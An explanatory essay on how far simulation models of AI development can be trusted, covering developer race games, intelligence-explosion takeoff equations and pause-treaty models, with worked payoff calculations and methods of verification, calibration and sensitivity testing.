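# How far simulation models of AI development can be trusted

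## What the models are and what testing them involves

Simulation models of AI development are equations or computer programs that represent the companies, governments and research processes behind AI. Because nobody can rerun the development of AI under different rules, researchers write down how they think developers behave, or how research speeds up further research, and compute what would follow. They use the results to argue about regulation, how fast AI will improve, and whether rival countries could agree to slow down.

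Three results illustrate the range. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled developers racing to reach "AI supremacy" and found that, when supremacy is near, those who completely ignore safety win. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI takes over research. In that simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which the growth equation goes to infinity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculated how long two rival powers could sustain a voluntary pause in developing the most advanced AI, which was 18.9 months in its main example.

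Each of these outcomes was calculated from assumptions and numbers rather than observed. A reader who wants to rely on one needs a way to check how far to trust the assumptions, the numbers and the calculation. Researchers who simulate economies and societies have faced the same problem for decades, and the tests they developed apply quite well to simulations of AI development.

### Three families of model

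A race model is a game-theoretic or agent-based model in which developers choose between speed and safety while competing to be first. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent-based model is a simulation in which each actor follows its own rules and the overall outcome arises from their interactions. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when the more successful ones are copied more often. They simulate 100 virtual developers, each of which always follows safety procedures, always skips them, or starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move.

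The inputs are the number of development steps to the finish, the final prize, the smaller gains along the way, the cost of safety and the extra speed gained by skipping it. They also include the probability that an unsafe developer suffers a disaster and the probability that someone catches it skipping safety measures. The output is the long-run share of the population that follows each rule. In the standard run, the prize is 10,000 and each step yields 4, but these amounts are not in dollars and the steps do not correspond to months.

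A takeoff model describes how fast AI capability grows once AI does AI research. It is usually a growth equation that the modeller runs many times with sampled parameters, and it need not include competing developers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the central loop. The amount of AI research labour equals the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. A gain in efficiency therefore adds labour, which finds further gains. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against the loop. In the equation, growth accelerates without limit if the loop is stronger than the rising difficulty, but not if it is weaker. Davidson and colleagues extend the idea to several research sectors that feed one another, and add a financial loop in which higher output pays for more research.

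Other takeoff models forecast dates. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, starts with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The model projects this trend forward and adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for the help that developers get from AI. It then tracks the growth of "research taste", the ability to pick good experiments and learn from them. It produces probability distributions over the dates of a series of milestones. An early milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and the last is superintelligence.

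The evaluation group METR, which supplies the time-horizon measurements, published a rival model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

The remaining family consists of models of a rule or treaty. Their inputs are the terms of the rule and what each party gains from complying and from cheating, and their outputs are the conditions under which the parties would comply. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause, but installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that cheats late in the pause therefore needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that cheats early. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years in. As catch-up time shortens, each side needs more monitoring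 to deter the other. Once it falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a moratorium on superintelligence with a simpler game in which two states each choose to race or pause. The inputs are the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% after reviewing surveys of experts. The result is a map with four regions: both states pause out of self-interest; both race; each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same; or the leader pauses and the laggard races.

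The families overlap. For instance, Gan's treaty model contains a complete takeoff model, so a mistake in the growth equation would change the month in which the treaty stops holding.

### Why modellers needed tests

Conventional economic models assume that people maximise some well-defined quantity, which rules out most of the behaviour one could imagine. Agent-based modellers dropped that restriction to represent people who learn, imitate and work with partial information. This left them a great deal of freedom in how they build their models. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017) note in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* that researchers can take different routes depending on their expertise, background and theoretical leanings. Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta count over-parameterisation among the field's core problems. A model with enough adjustable numbers can match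 almost any record, so a match is weak evidence that the model is right.

Data are also scarce, because history provides only one run of events to compare with a model's many simulated runs. And different mechanisms can produce the same evidence. For example, a company might drop a safety test before a launch because it feared a rival or because it thought the test was useless, and the record would look the same either way. A race model would reproduce that record but could still be wrong about the cause.

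These problems are worse in AI. Fagiolo and colleagues describe a common order of work in economics: identify some regularities in real data, specify the model, check that its output resembles the data, and only then try out policies on it. The race and treaty models above skip the third step, checking output against data. Han and colleagues argue for a theoretical model on the grounds that data on the AI race is hard to get. That is a fair reason to build one, but it leaves out the check that would normally give people some reason to trust the model.

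Takeoff models draw on more data, about computing power and test scores, but those data come from before AI did most of the research, and the models describe what happens afterwards. These models are not fully agent-based, but the same tests apply to them because the problems come from unmeasured parameters and untested mechanisms, and a growth equation can have many of both.

The field that devised these tests may not always apply them. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021) complain in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* that validation "too often stays on a rather rudimentary level".

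### The terms

The table gives the testing vocabulary, with an example of each term from the models above.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that the program computes what its description says | In the game of Han and colleagues, a developer 1.5 times as fast as its rival should finish a 100-step race in about 67 rounds. Does the program agree? |
| Validation | Checking that the model represents the world well enough for its stated purpose | Do real AI companies imitate their more successful rivals, as the simulated ones do? |
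| Calibration | Choosing parameter values so that the model agrees with data or with other evidence | Gan sets the yield of safety research at 0.086 a month so that the chance of catastrophe under regulation comes out at 40% |
| Docking | Testing whether two separately built models give the same results under matched conditions | Feed the models of METR and the AI Futures Project the same forecast of computing power and compare their dates for the same milestone |
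| Stylized fact | A broad, simplified regularity in data that a model is asked to reproduce | AI time horizons have grown roughly exponentially |
| Identifiability | Whether the available data could single out one set of parameter values, or one model, from its rivals | Can the time horizons measured so far separate a constant doubling time from one that slowly shortens? |
| Sensitivity analysis | Measuring how much the output changes when inputs or assumptions change | Gan halves the cost of monitoring and the pause lasts through month 31.8; at double the cost it cannot begin |
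| Out-of-sample test | Comparing a model with data that were not used to build or tune it | Compare the December 2025 forecasts of the AI Futures Project with the events of 2026 |

The word "calibration" can mislead, because the targets a model is fitted to are sometimes judgments rather than measurements. Gan's 40% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the targets in it as judgments. Matching such a target makes the model consistent with the scenario but doesn't show whether the scenario is any good.

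Authors also use these terms differently. In *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) use "program validity" for what is labelled verification in the table, and reserve "empirical validity" for the fit between a model and data. Verification also has its own literature. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) classify the ways a simulation can go wrong while it is being built and propose activities for avoiding each.

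Identifiability is probably the least familiar term, and it may matter most for takeoff models. METR points to one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the one before. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. If the record to date fits both settings, someone has to choose between them by judgment. Windrum and colleagues pass on a referee's suggestion that, in cases like this, a modeller with a policy question can accept several models that the evidence hasn't ruled out, provided they all give the same answer.

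An out-of-sample test is less strict when the modeller already knows the data used for the test. If a modeller sets aside the last two years of data, tunes the model on the rest and then checks the fit, they have usually seen those two years already. If the first fit is poor, they may be tempted to adjust the model and try again, and after a few rounds the reserved data have shaped the model as much as the other data did. Publishing forecasts before the events avoids this problem.

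### What a model is for

The phrase "well enough for its stated purpose" matters in the definition of validation because a model that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Steinbacher and colleagues cite a list by Bruce Edmonds, a specialist in social simulation, of seven purposes: prediction, explanation, description, theoretical exposition, illustration, analogy and social learning. Edmonds and co-authors ask for different evidence for each purpose, and for a separate justification every time someone uses a model for a new one.

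Prediction is the most demanding use of a model. The model has to anticipate facts that its builders did not know, with useful accuracy, more than once and under conditions stated beforehand. Why it succeeds is secondary. The AI Futures Model is predictive because it gives dates. Only some of its parameter values rest on data, and its builders call the rest "intuitive guesses". One of them moves the model's median by hand from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. This is candid and sensible, but it means that the published forecast is partly a person's opinion of the model, which makes it harder to say later whether the model itself was right.

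A model meant to explain needs a plausible mechanism and real outcomes for it to reproduce. Ideally it should match several patterns at once, and the match should survive small changes in the set-up. None of the race or treaty models above qualifies, because there are no real outcomes for them to match. A model meant to describe represents one or a few observed cases and documents the evidence for each element, which none of the models above does either. A descriptive model of a single rushed product launch, based on interviews and internal schedules, would be a useful check on the assumptions about motives in race models.

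Theoretical exposition means working out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general. It needs correct code and a thorough search through the parameter values, and it supports no conclusion about the world. The race model of Han and colleagues is an example. They vary the length of the race, the risk of disaster, the speed advantage and the chance of detection, and they repeat the analysis with more than two competitors and with disasters that harm everyone. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth is also exposition, but their six-year figure is not, because it depends on numbers calibrated to recent trends. Anyone who wants to use that figure as a forecast has to defend it as one.

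An illustration makes an idea clear through a single worked case, and needs only to be clear and honest about its limits. Gan presents the figure of 18.9 months as an illustration, writing that the numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of national capabilities or of risk. The idea it conveys, that a pause becomes harder to police as computing power accumulates, can be valuable even if the figure is wrong. Illustrations can also serve as counter-examples. Many critics of a moratorium hold that racing is always in a state's interest, and Roussel and colleagues need only one coherent case in which it is not to refute that claim. They go further when they argue from opinion polls and expert statements that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible, which is a claim about actual governments that the game alone cannot support.

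An analogy is looser still. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Other writers, whom Roussel and colleagues cite, call it a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the best choice for any player who expects it from the other side. Either comparison may suggest good questions, but neither has a fixed relation to evidence, so they can't settle which game the United States and China are playing.

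The last purpose, social learning, covers models that a group builds together to find out what its members agree on. The test is whether the members take part and come to understand one another better. No AI model here fits exactly, but the AI Futures Project comes close with a website where readers can replace the builders' guesses with their own and see how the predicted dates change. Two people who disagree about takeoff can at least find out which parameter they disagree about, though agreeing on its value would not make that value correct.

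### From exposition to prediction

The race model of Han and colleagues shows how easily a result can lose its conditions before it reaches the public. If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, unsafe developers take over the population in a short race only when their risk of disaster is below about 78%. Above that, safe developers take over. Below about 33%, unsafe development is also better for the population as a whole, so rules against it would reduce welfare. Regulation helps between the two thresholds, where safety would be better for everyone but imitation leads developers away from it. The paper's abstract already omits the upper threshold when it describes those who ignore safety as "bound to win the race", though it does say that regulation helps only under specific conditions.

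Members of the same team then described the work in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They say the purpose of the simulation is "to predict how real-world AI races might pan out". They call short races "AI sprints", in which the developers who always overlook safety always win, and they advise regulators to find out how long each race will last and give priority to those that will end soonest. They leave out both thresholds, and the race now ends with "a functional AI product" rather than supremacy in some domain.

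The article calls the model theoretical and its races hypothetical, and it hedges most of its advice with "may" or "suggests". But no new evidence had appeared between the paper and the article. Nobody had measured the disaster risk or the speed advantage for any actual AI product, and without both numbers a regulator cannot tell whether regulating a given race would help or do harm. The exposition may be sound, but to use it as a prediction, someone would have to supply those measurements and then correctly predict the outcomes of a few races.

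### The order of the tests

It is best to examine such a model on its own terms before comparing it with the world. The reviewer first writes out its equations and payoffs and notes its intended purpose. The next two checks are whether the program works as described and whether an independent rebuild or a rival model gives the same results. The reviewer then traces each number to its source, asks whether the data could distinguish this model from its competitors, and changes the assumptions to see which results survive. After that, the reviewer compares the simulated decision-makers with real ones and scores any forecasts against what happened. Policy recommendations come last, because a fault at any earlier stage can overturn them. Testing of a theoretical exposition can stop after the changes of assumption if nobody uses it to make claims about the world, but a forecast of a date needs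 every test up to and including the scoring.

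## Writing the model out: a race game and a takeoff equation

A reviewer's first task is to restate the model completely enough that someone else could build it from the restatement alone. This takes more work than reading the paper, because the main text usually focuses on the story and leaves some rules to an appendix or the code. Restating the model also tests how fully it has been specified, since wherever the reviewer has to guess a rule, another modeller could guess differently and get different results.

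Since 2006, agent-based modellers have had a standard form for describing their models, the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol. The overview gives the model's purpose, its actors, the variables that describe them and the order of events. The design concepts explain the ideas behind the model, such as how actors learn and where chance comes in. The details cover the starting state, any outside data, and the "submodels", which are the equations or rules for each process. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) argue in *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* that the form can in principle describe any type of simulation, so it suits a growth equation too. In a supplement, *Summary ODD*, Grimm (2020) recommends writing the full description, and ideally having other people read it, before writing any summary.

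*ODD+LLM* (2026) reviews 28 simulations whose actors run on language models and looks for places where an independent programmer would have to guess. This is a good test of a model's description, and it matters more now that language models can turn an ODD description into a working program. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that such code may not match the intended logic. If the description omits a rule, the program will probably still run using a rule that nobody chose.

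### A race among many developers

In the race model of Han and colleagues, two developers drawn from the population meet in a race of W steps. In each round, each developer chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development costs 1 and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves at speed s, which is 1.5 in the main runs. The developers split a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a prize of 10,000, or half of it in a tie. A developer that is always Unsafe loses everything with probability p. The model represents regulation simply, as a fixed chance in each round that an unsafe developer is caught and earns nothing for that round.

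Developers copy each other based on average payoff per round, and both thresholds in the previous section follow from this. In a race of 100 steps, two Safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds, so each earns 50 a round. Two Unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, so each earns 75 a round if they escape disaster. An Unsafe developer racing a Safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round. The other gains are small enough to ignore. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when 50 is more than 75(1 − p), where p is the risk of disaster, which means a risk above 33%.

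The risk threshold is different when developers imitate those who earn more. Suppose half the population is Safe and half Unsafe. Safe developers earn 50 against each other and almost nothing against Unsafe ones, so they average about 25. Unsafe developers average 112.5(1 − p), where p is the risk. Safe developers therefore earn more only if p is above 78%.

"Social welfare" in this model is the average payoff of the developers. The model excludes customers and bystanders, and even when a disaster can spread, it reaches only the other developers in the race. The finding that regulation does harm below a risk of 33% therefore leaves out most of the people a regulator is supposed to protect.

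The longer the race, the less the prize matters compared with the benefit developers earn at each step. With a prize of 10,000 and a benefit of 4 a step, the two matter about equally in a race of 2,500 steps. In a race of a million steps, the prize adds only about 0.01 a step, so the benefit makes up nearly all of the payoff. For these slow races, Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should sometimes encourage risk-taking, because imitation can make developers more cautious than is good for them.

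Part of that conclusion depends on a rule that the main text does not state, so anyone rebuilding the model would have to guess it. Against an Unsafe opponent, the developer that starts safely and then copies its opponent's moves plays Unsafe from the second round on. The main text makes the risk of disaster proportional to the share of Unsafe moves, so this conditional developer should face nearly the full risk, but the printed payoff formula gives it none. The formula makes sense if disaster can strike only a developer that wins or ties, since the conditional developer always finishes just behind its Unsafe opponent.

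In a short race the choice hardly matters. In a very long race with no monitoring, the printed formula gives conditional developers the advantage over Unsafe ones at any risk above 25%, although all developers would earn more by being Unsafe up to a risk of 50%. The advice to encourage risk-taking applies between these two thresholds. If losers also bore the risk of their own unsafe work, the lower threshold would rise to 50% and this range would disappear. The advice would still hold at intermediate levels of monitoring, where Safe developers profit each time a rival is caught.

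### The two-player game in full

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reduces the race to a game short enough for volunteers to play and for a reader to check by hand. The table describes the game under the seven headings of the ODD protocol.

| ODD heading | The two-player race |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To study how competition and private risk affect the choice between speed and safety |
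| Entities, state variables and scales | Two developers, each with a position, accumulated earnings and a count of Unsafe rounds; a round has no length in months |
| Process overview and scheduling | Both choose at the same time, collect the round's payoffs and advance; at the end of round 5 and of every later round, the race stops with a 20% chance |
| Design concepts | Developers see each other's past moves and positions; chance decides the length of the race and whether a disaster happens; rules of behaviour spread by imitation |
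| Initialization | Both start at zero |
| Input data | None |
| Submodels | The round payoffs, the prize, the risk and the copying rule, all described below |

Each round's payoffs use the same cost of 1 and benefit of 4 as before. Two Safe developers get 1 each, which is half the benefit minus the cost. Two Unsafe developers get 2 each. If their choices differ, the Unsafe developer gets three-fifths of the benefit, or 2.4, and the Safe one gets the remaining 1.6 minus the cost, or 0.6. A Safe move advances a developer by 1 and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Whoever is ahead when the race stops wins 100, and a tie gives each 50.

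Only a developer that wins or ties can suffer a disaster, and it then loses the prize and all its earnings. Its chance of disaster is the maximum risk p multiplied by the share of rounds in which it was Unsafe, so a developer that was Unsafe in a third of the rounds faces a risk of p/3.

The race lasts nine rounds on average. For developers that never change their behaviour, the expected payoffs need nothing more than multiplication.

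| | Against an always-Safe opponent | Against an always-Unsafe opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | (9 × 2.4 + 100)(1 − p) = 121.6(1 − p) | (9 × 2 + 50)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p) |

If everyone is Safe, a developer that switches to Unsafe changes its payoff from 59 to 121.6(1 − p), and loses only if p is above 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51%. If everyone is Unsafe, a developer that switches to Safe changes its payoff from 68(1 − p) to 5.4, and gains only if p is above 1 − 5.4/68, or about 92%. Between 51% and 92%, all-Safe and all-Unsafe are both stable, because no developer gains by being the only one to change.

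The upper threshold is so high because a lone Safe developer is certain to lose the race. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, a 10% chance of keeping 68 is worth 6.8, more than a guaranteed 5.4.

The payoffs also have a lower threshold at p = 1 − 59/68, or about 13%, above which two Safe developers earn more than two Unsafe ones. Between 13% and 51%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and between 51% and 92% it is a trust dilemma. Commentators who disagree about which of these games describes the AI race may be disagreeing about the size of the risk.

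These thresholds differ from those of the larger model even though unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast in both. In the larger model, a faster pair finishes sooner and so earns its prize in fewer rounds. Here chance alone ends the race, so speed decides who wins, but two fast developers finish no sooner than two slow ones. The point at which mutual safety becomes worthwhile therefore falls from 33% to 13%. The assumption that "unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast" is consistent with either model.

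The ambiguity in the stopping rule is less harmful. A phrase such as "after round 5, each additional round ends the game with a 20% chance" could mean that the first draw comes at the end of round 5, which gives nine rounds on average, or at the end of round 6, which gives ten. Fernández Domingos and Han told their participants the average was ten and later corrected it to nine, describing the error as an arithmetic mistake. With ten rounds the two thresholds would be about 52% and 91%, so the ambiguity makes little difference.

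### Imitation, mutation and conditional strategies

When two outcomes are both stable, the payoffs alone do not determine which one a population ends up in. That depends on where it starts and how developers change their behaviour. In both models a developer compares its payoff with that of another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other developer's payoff minus its own. The number β is the strength of selection. At zero, developers copy at random, with a 50% chance whatever the payoffs. If the other developer earns 10 more, the chance of copying is about 52% with β at 0.01, 73% with β at 0.1, and practically 100% with β at 2. Since β multiplies the payoffs, its value means little unless the modeller also reports the scale on which they are measured.

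Strong selection moves the population towards whichever strategy currently earns more. In the two-player game at a maximum risk of 60%, Safe developers earn more only when they make up over 68% of the population. That threshold falls to 50% at a maximum risk of 66%, and to about 3% at a maximum risk of 90%. A population that starts evenly split would therefore become all Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and all Safe at 90%, although both outcomes are stable at both risk levels.

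Mutation is the chance that a developer adopts a strategy at random instead of copying. It can carry a population over a tipping point and keeps rare strategies from disappearing for good. Han and colleagues make mutation so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. They can then calculate the chance of a takeover for every pair of strategies, and from these the share of time the population spends in each uniform state. A result of "90% Unsafe" therefore means that all developers are Unsafe 90% of the time, though a newspaper reader would probably take it to mean that nine companies in ten are Unsafe at any one moment.

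Fernández Domingos and Han allow more mutation, so several strategies can coexist. Their reference case has a selection strength (β) of 2 and a mutation rate of 2%, but much weaker selection and a mutation rate of 5% came closest to how people played.

So far each developer has followed one fixed course. Fernández Domingos and Han add two conditional strategies, one that starts Safe and one that starts Unsafe, and both copy the opponent's last move from the second round on. Half of the result above then no longer holds, because always being Safe is not stable at any of the three risk levels they study (10%, 60% and 90%).

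For example, in a nine-round race at the highest risk, a developer that starts Unsafe against an always-Safe opponent gains half a step in the first round and plays Safe from then on. It wins the full prize, and because it was Unsafe in only one of the nine rounds, its chance of disaster is 10% instead of 90%. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout.

All-Unsafe also becomes less secure at high risk. A conditional developer that starts Safe against an Unsafe opponent falls half a step behind and stays there. It collects about 16.6 in round payoffs and never wins, so it never faces the risk. An always-Unsafe developer in the same position expects only 6.8. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable strategy is the one that starts Safe and then copies its opponent, while at 10% and 60% the stable strategies are the two that start Unsafe.

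This result depends heavily on the rule that only winners risk disaster. If losers also risked their earnings in proportion to their Unsafe rounds, the 16.6 would shrink to about 3.3, and a population of Unsafe developers could keep out the conditional newcomer even at a risk of 90%. The rule is realistic for a failure that happens only when the winning product goes on sale, but a laboratory accident could as easily happen to a company in second place.

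The choice of strategies matters as much as the choice of payoffs. In the smaller game, a conditional developer that starts Unsafe makes unconditional safety unstable, but Han and colleagues did not include that strategy. They found that adding a different conditional developer to the two fixed strategies left the short-race thresholds unchanged, which does not show that the list of strategies is unimportant.

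Both models leave out a good deal:

- The two-player game has no third competitor, no regulator and no reputation to lose, and its disasters harm nobody but the developer.
- Developers in both models know the payoffs and the risk, while real companies have to estimate them and may disagree.
- Safety is a choice between two options, so a company cannot run some tests and skip others.
- The conditional strategies respond to the opponent's last move, but not to how far behind a developer has fallen.
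- Han and colleagues note that the discovery of unsafe work might itself slow the race down, and that general AI would probably require several linked races. Their model has neither.

### The takeoff equation

Takeoff models replace these choices with a growth process. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from an equation that economists use for innovation:

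dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to scale on research labour. Doubling the labour doubles the speed if λ is 1, but if λ is lower, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in the race models, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With labour held constant and β at 1, each doubling of A halves its percentage growth rate.

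The loop closes when AI does all the research. If software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour, then E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + e), where e = λ − β and c = k^λ.

The percentage growth rate is then c × A^e. If e is positive, the growth rate rises as A rises. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If e is negative, A keeps rising but by a smaller and smaller percentage. The returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1 exactly when e is positive.

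When e is positive, A reaches infinity at a definite date. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the current speed, and adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives a finite total:

T = 1 / (e × g), where g = c × A₀^e is the growth rate at the start.

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier estimates, whose origins are examined in a later test. These values give e = 0.39 and r = 1.386. If the doubling time is 4.5 months, the starting growth rate is 0.154 a month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.5), so the blow-up comes after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months.

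The next table compares this case with two others that have the same β and the same initial growth rate. Each entry is the factor by which A has grown.

| Month | r = 0.8 | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 1.386 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 26 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 10 | 377 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 12 | about 4,100 |
| 16.65 | 7.9 | 13 | infinite |

For the first six months, an observer would have trouble telling the three cases apart, and most of the explosion happens in the last few weeks. The r = 0.8 and r = 1 cases take much longer to diverge. After ten years, A has multiplied about 2,200 times with r = 0.8 and about 100 million times with r = 1.

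The blow-up date depends on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. In the calculation above, it describes the growth rate at the start, but because growth is already speeding up, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the blow-up moves to 19.0 months. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so an endless series of them adds up to 19 months.

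Chan and colleagues use this second reading and report about 17 months as the time until progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start. This figure is different from the blow-up at 16.7 months, when A becomes infinite. They describe A becoming infinite as a point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

The ratio r determines whether a blow-up happens but not when. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.386 but doubles the wait to about 33 months, so a forecast that reports only r is incomplete. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.39 with the values used here. That is so close to 1.386 that a reader could confuse the two definitions without noticing.

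The λ value of 1.40 is also questionable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes λ as at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by about 2.6. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and there would be no explosion. This comparison is a little unfair, because estimating both together with λ capped at 1 would probably lower β as well, but it shows how close the main result is to the boundary.

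Writing out the equation also exposes the step E = kA. This step is natural if A measures how efficiently an AI system runs, since halving the computing power a system needs lets twice as many copies run. But if A measures how efficiently a developer can train a system of a given ability, a higher A brings more capable systems rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that greater ability is equivalent to a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". The existing estimates of r use training efficiency.

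The equation leaves out the computing power and data that experiments need. It assumes that AI does every research task from the first day. It puts no ceiling on A, although physical limits must eventually impose one. It also leaves out rival companies and any decision to slow down, so it cannot show how a race would affect a takeoff. The AI Futures Model includes several of these missing parts but requires many more parameters.

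Leaving out delays changes the mathematics more than any of the equation's other omissions. The equation adds every improvement to the research workforce at once, whereas real improvements have to wait for training and deployment. Li and colleagues prove that if this wait has any fixed length, however short, A never reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly finds that when progress comes in separate steps, a blow-up requires the time for each cycle of improvement to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

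Growth can be extremely fast even without a blow-up. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, Li and colleagues find that the logarithm of A, and so the number of digits in A, eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

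## Checking that the program does what its authors say

Once a model has a full written description, a reviewer can check whether the program matches it. This check is called verification, and it requires no data about the world.

The reviewer starts by comparing the code with the description, checking that the code uses every quantity described and that the description explains every rule in the code. A described quantity that the code never uses cannot affect the results.

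Some mistakes are hard to find by reading the code, so the reviewer also checks that the program gives the known answer for extreme values. In the race model of Han and colleagues, setting the strength of selection to zero makes developers copy each other at random, so each of the three strategies should dominate the population a third of the time. In the takeoff equation, setting λ equal to β should give exactly exponential growth.

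If a model is meant to describe a continuing trend, the reviewer can also run it backwards from its starting date, and the output should resemble what happened in earlier years. Finally, the reviewer traces each published graph to the code that drew it and reruns that code.

### Errors and artefacts

Galán and colleagues recommend several of these checks and distinguish two kinds of fault. One, an error, occurs when the program differs from what its developer believes they have built. In one well-known artificial stock market, for example, a step meant to change the traders' rules without favouring any direction had an upward bias. Errors can also come from the computer's arithmetic. Most machines calculate 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 as slightly less than zero, so a rule for negative balances might apply to a balance that should be zero.

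An artefact is harder to find than a programming error because the program does what the developer meant. Every simulation needs some assumptions that the developer doesn't care about but that the program cannot run without, such as whether simulated people live on a grid of squares or hexagons. If an important result depends on one of these assumptions, and the developer believes it does not, the result is an artefact. Reading the code won't reveal this, so the reviewer has to replace the assumption with another and see whether the result still holds.

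Nobody can identify an error without knowing what the programmer intended. As Galán and colleagues point out, a program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 contains no error if its author wanted that rule. This problem arises in the race model of Han and colleagues, where the printed payoff formula exempts conditional developers from a risk that the main text seems to apply to them. A reviewer can see the conflict but would have to ask the authors which version they meant.

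### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the modelling behind that early date. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding work of a leading company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for each of its human engineers.

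Their simpler method extends METR's measurements of time horizons. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which was the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading AI of early 2025. The program runs many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and records when the horizon becomes long enough for a superhuman coder. In about half of the runs, the doubling time stays constant. In 45% of Lifland's runs and 40% of Jurkovic's, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in the remaining 10% of runs it takes 10% more. The program then moves the date earlier to account for AI's help to researchers, and later to account for the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap.

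In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which compares this program's code, only about 300 lines long, with the write-up. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication.

### Infinity after 45 months

Lifland and Jurkovic described their accelerating curve in words, without an equation, so titotal derived one. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. If S is the total time taken by an endless series of doublings, then

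S = 4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.9S = S − 4.5. Then 0.1S = 4.5, and S is 45 months. In general, whatever its starting value, the time horizon becomes infinite after T₀/α, where T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling time shortens.

A Reddit user tested the program by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the program's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, because more than half of the runs do not use the accelerating curve.

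The table shows why the two kinds of run respond so differently. It uses the central values and leaves out the adjustments for AI's help and for cost. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months of work (250 hours), while Lifland thought it would need ten years (20,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Starting horizon | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to infinity |
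|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% each time | 15 minutes | 29 | 37 | 45 |
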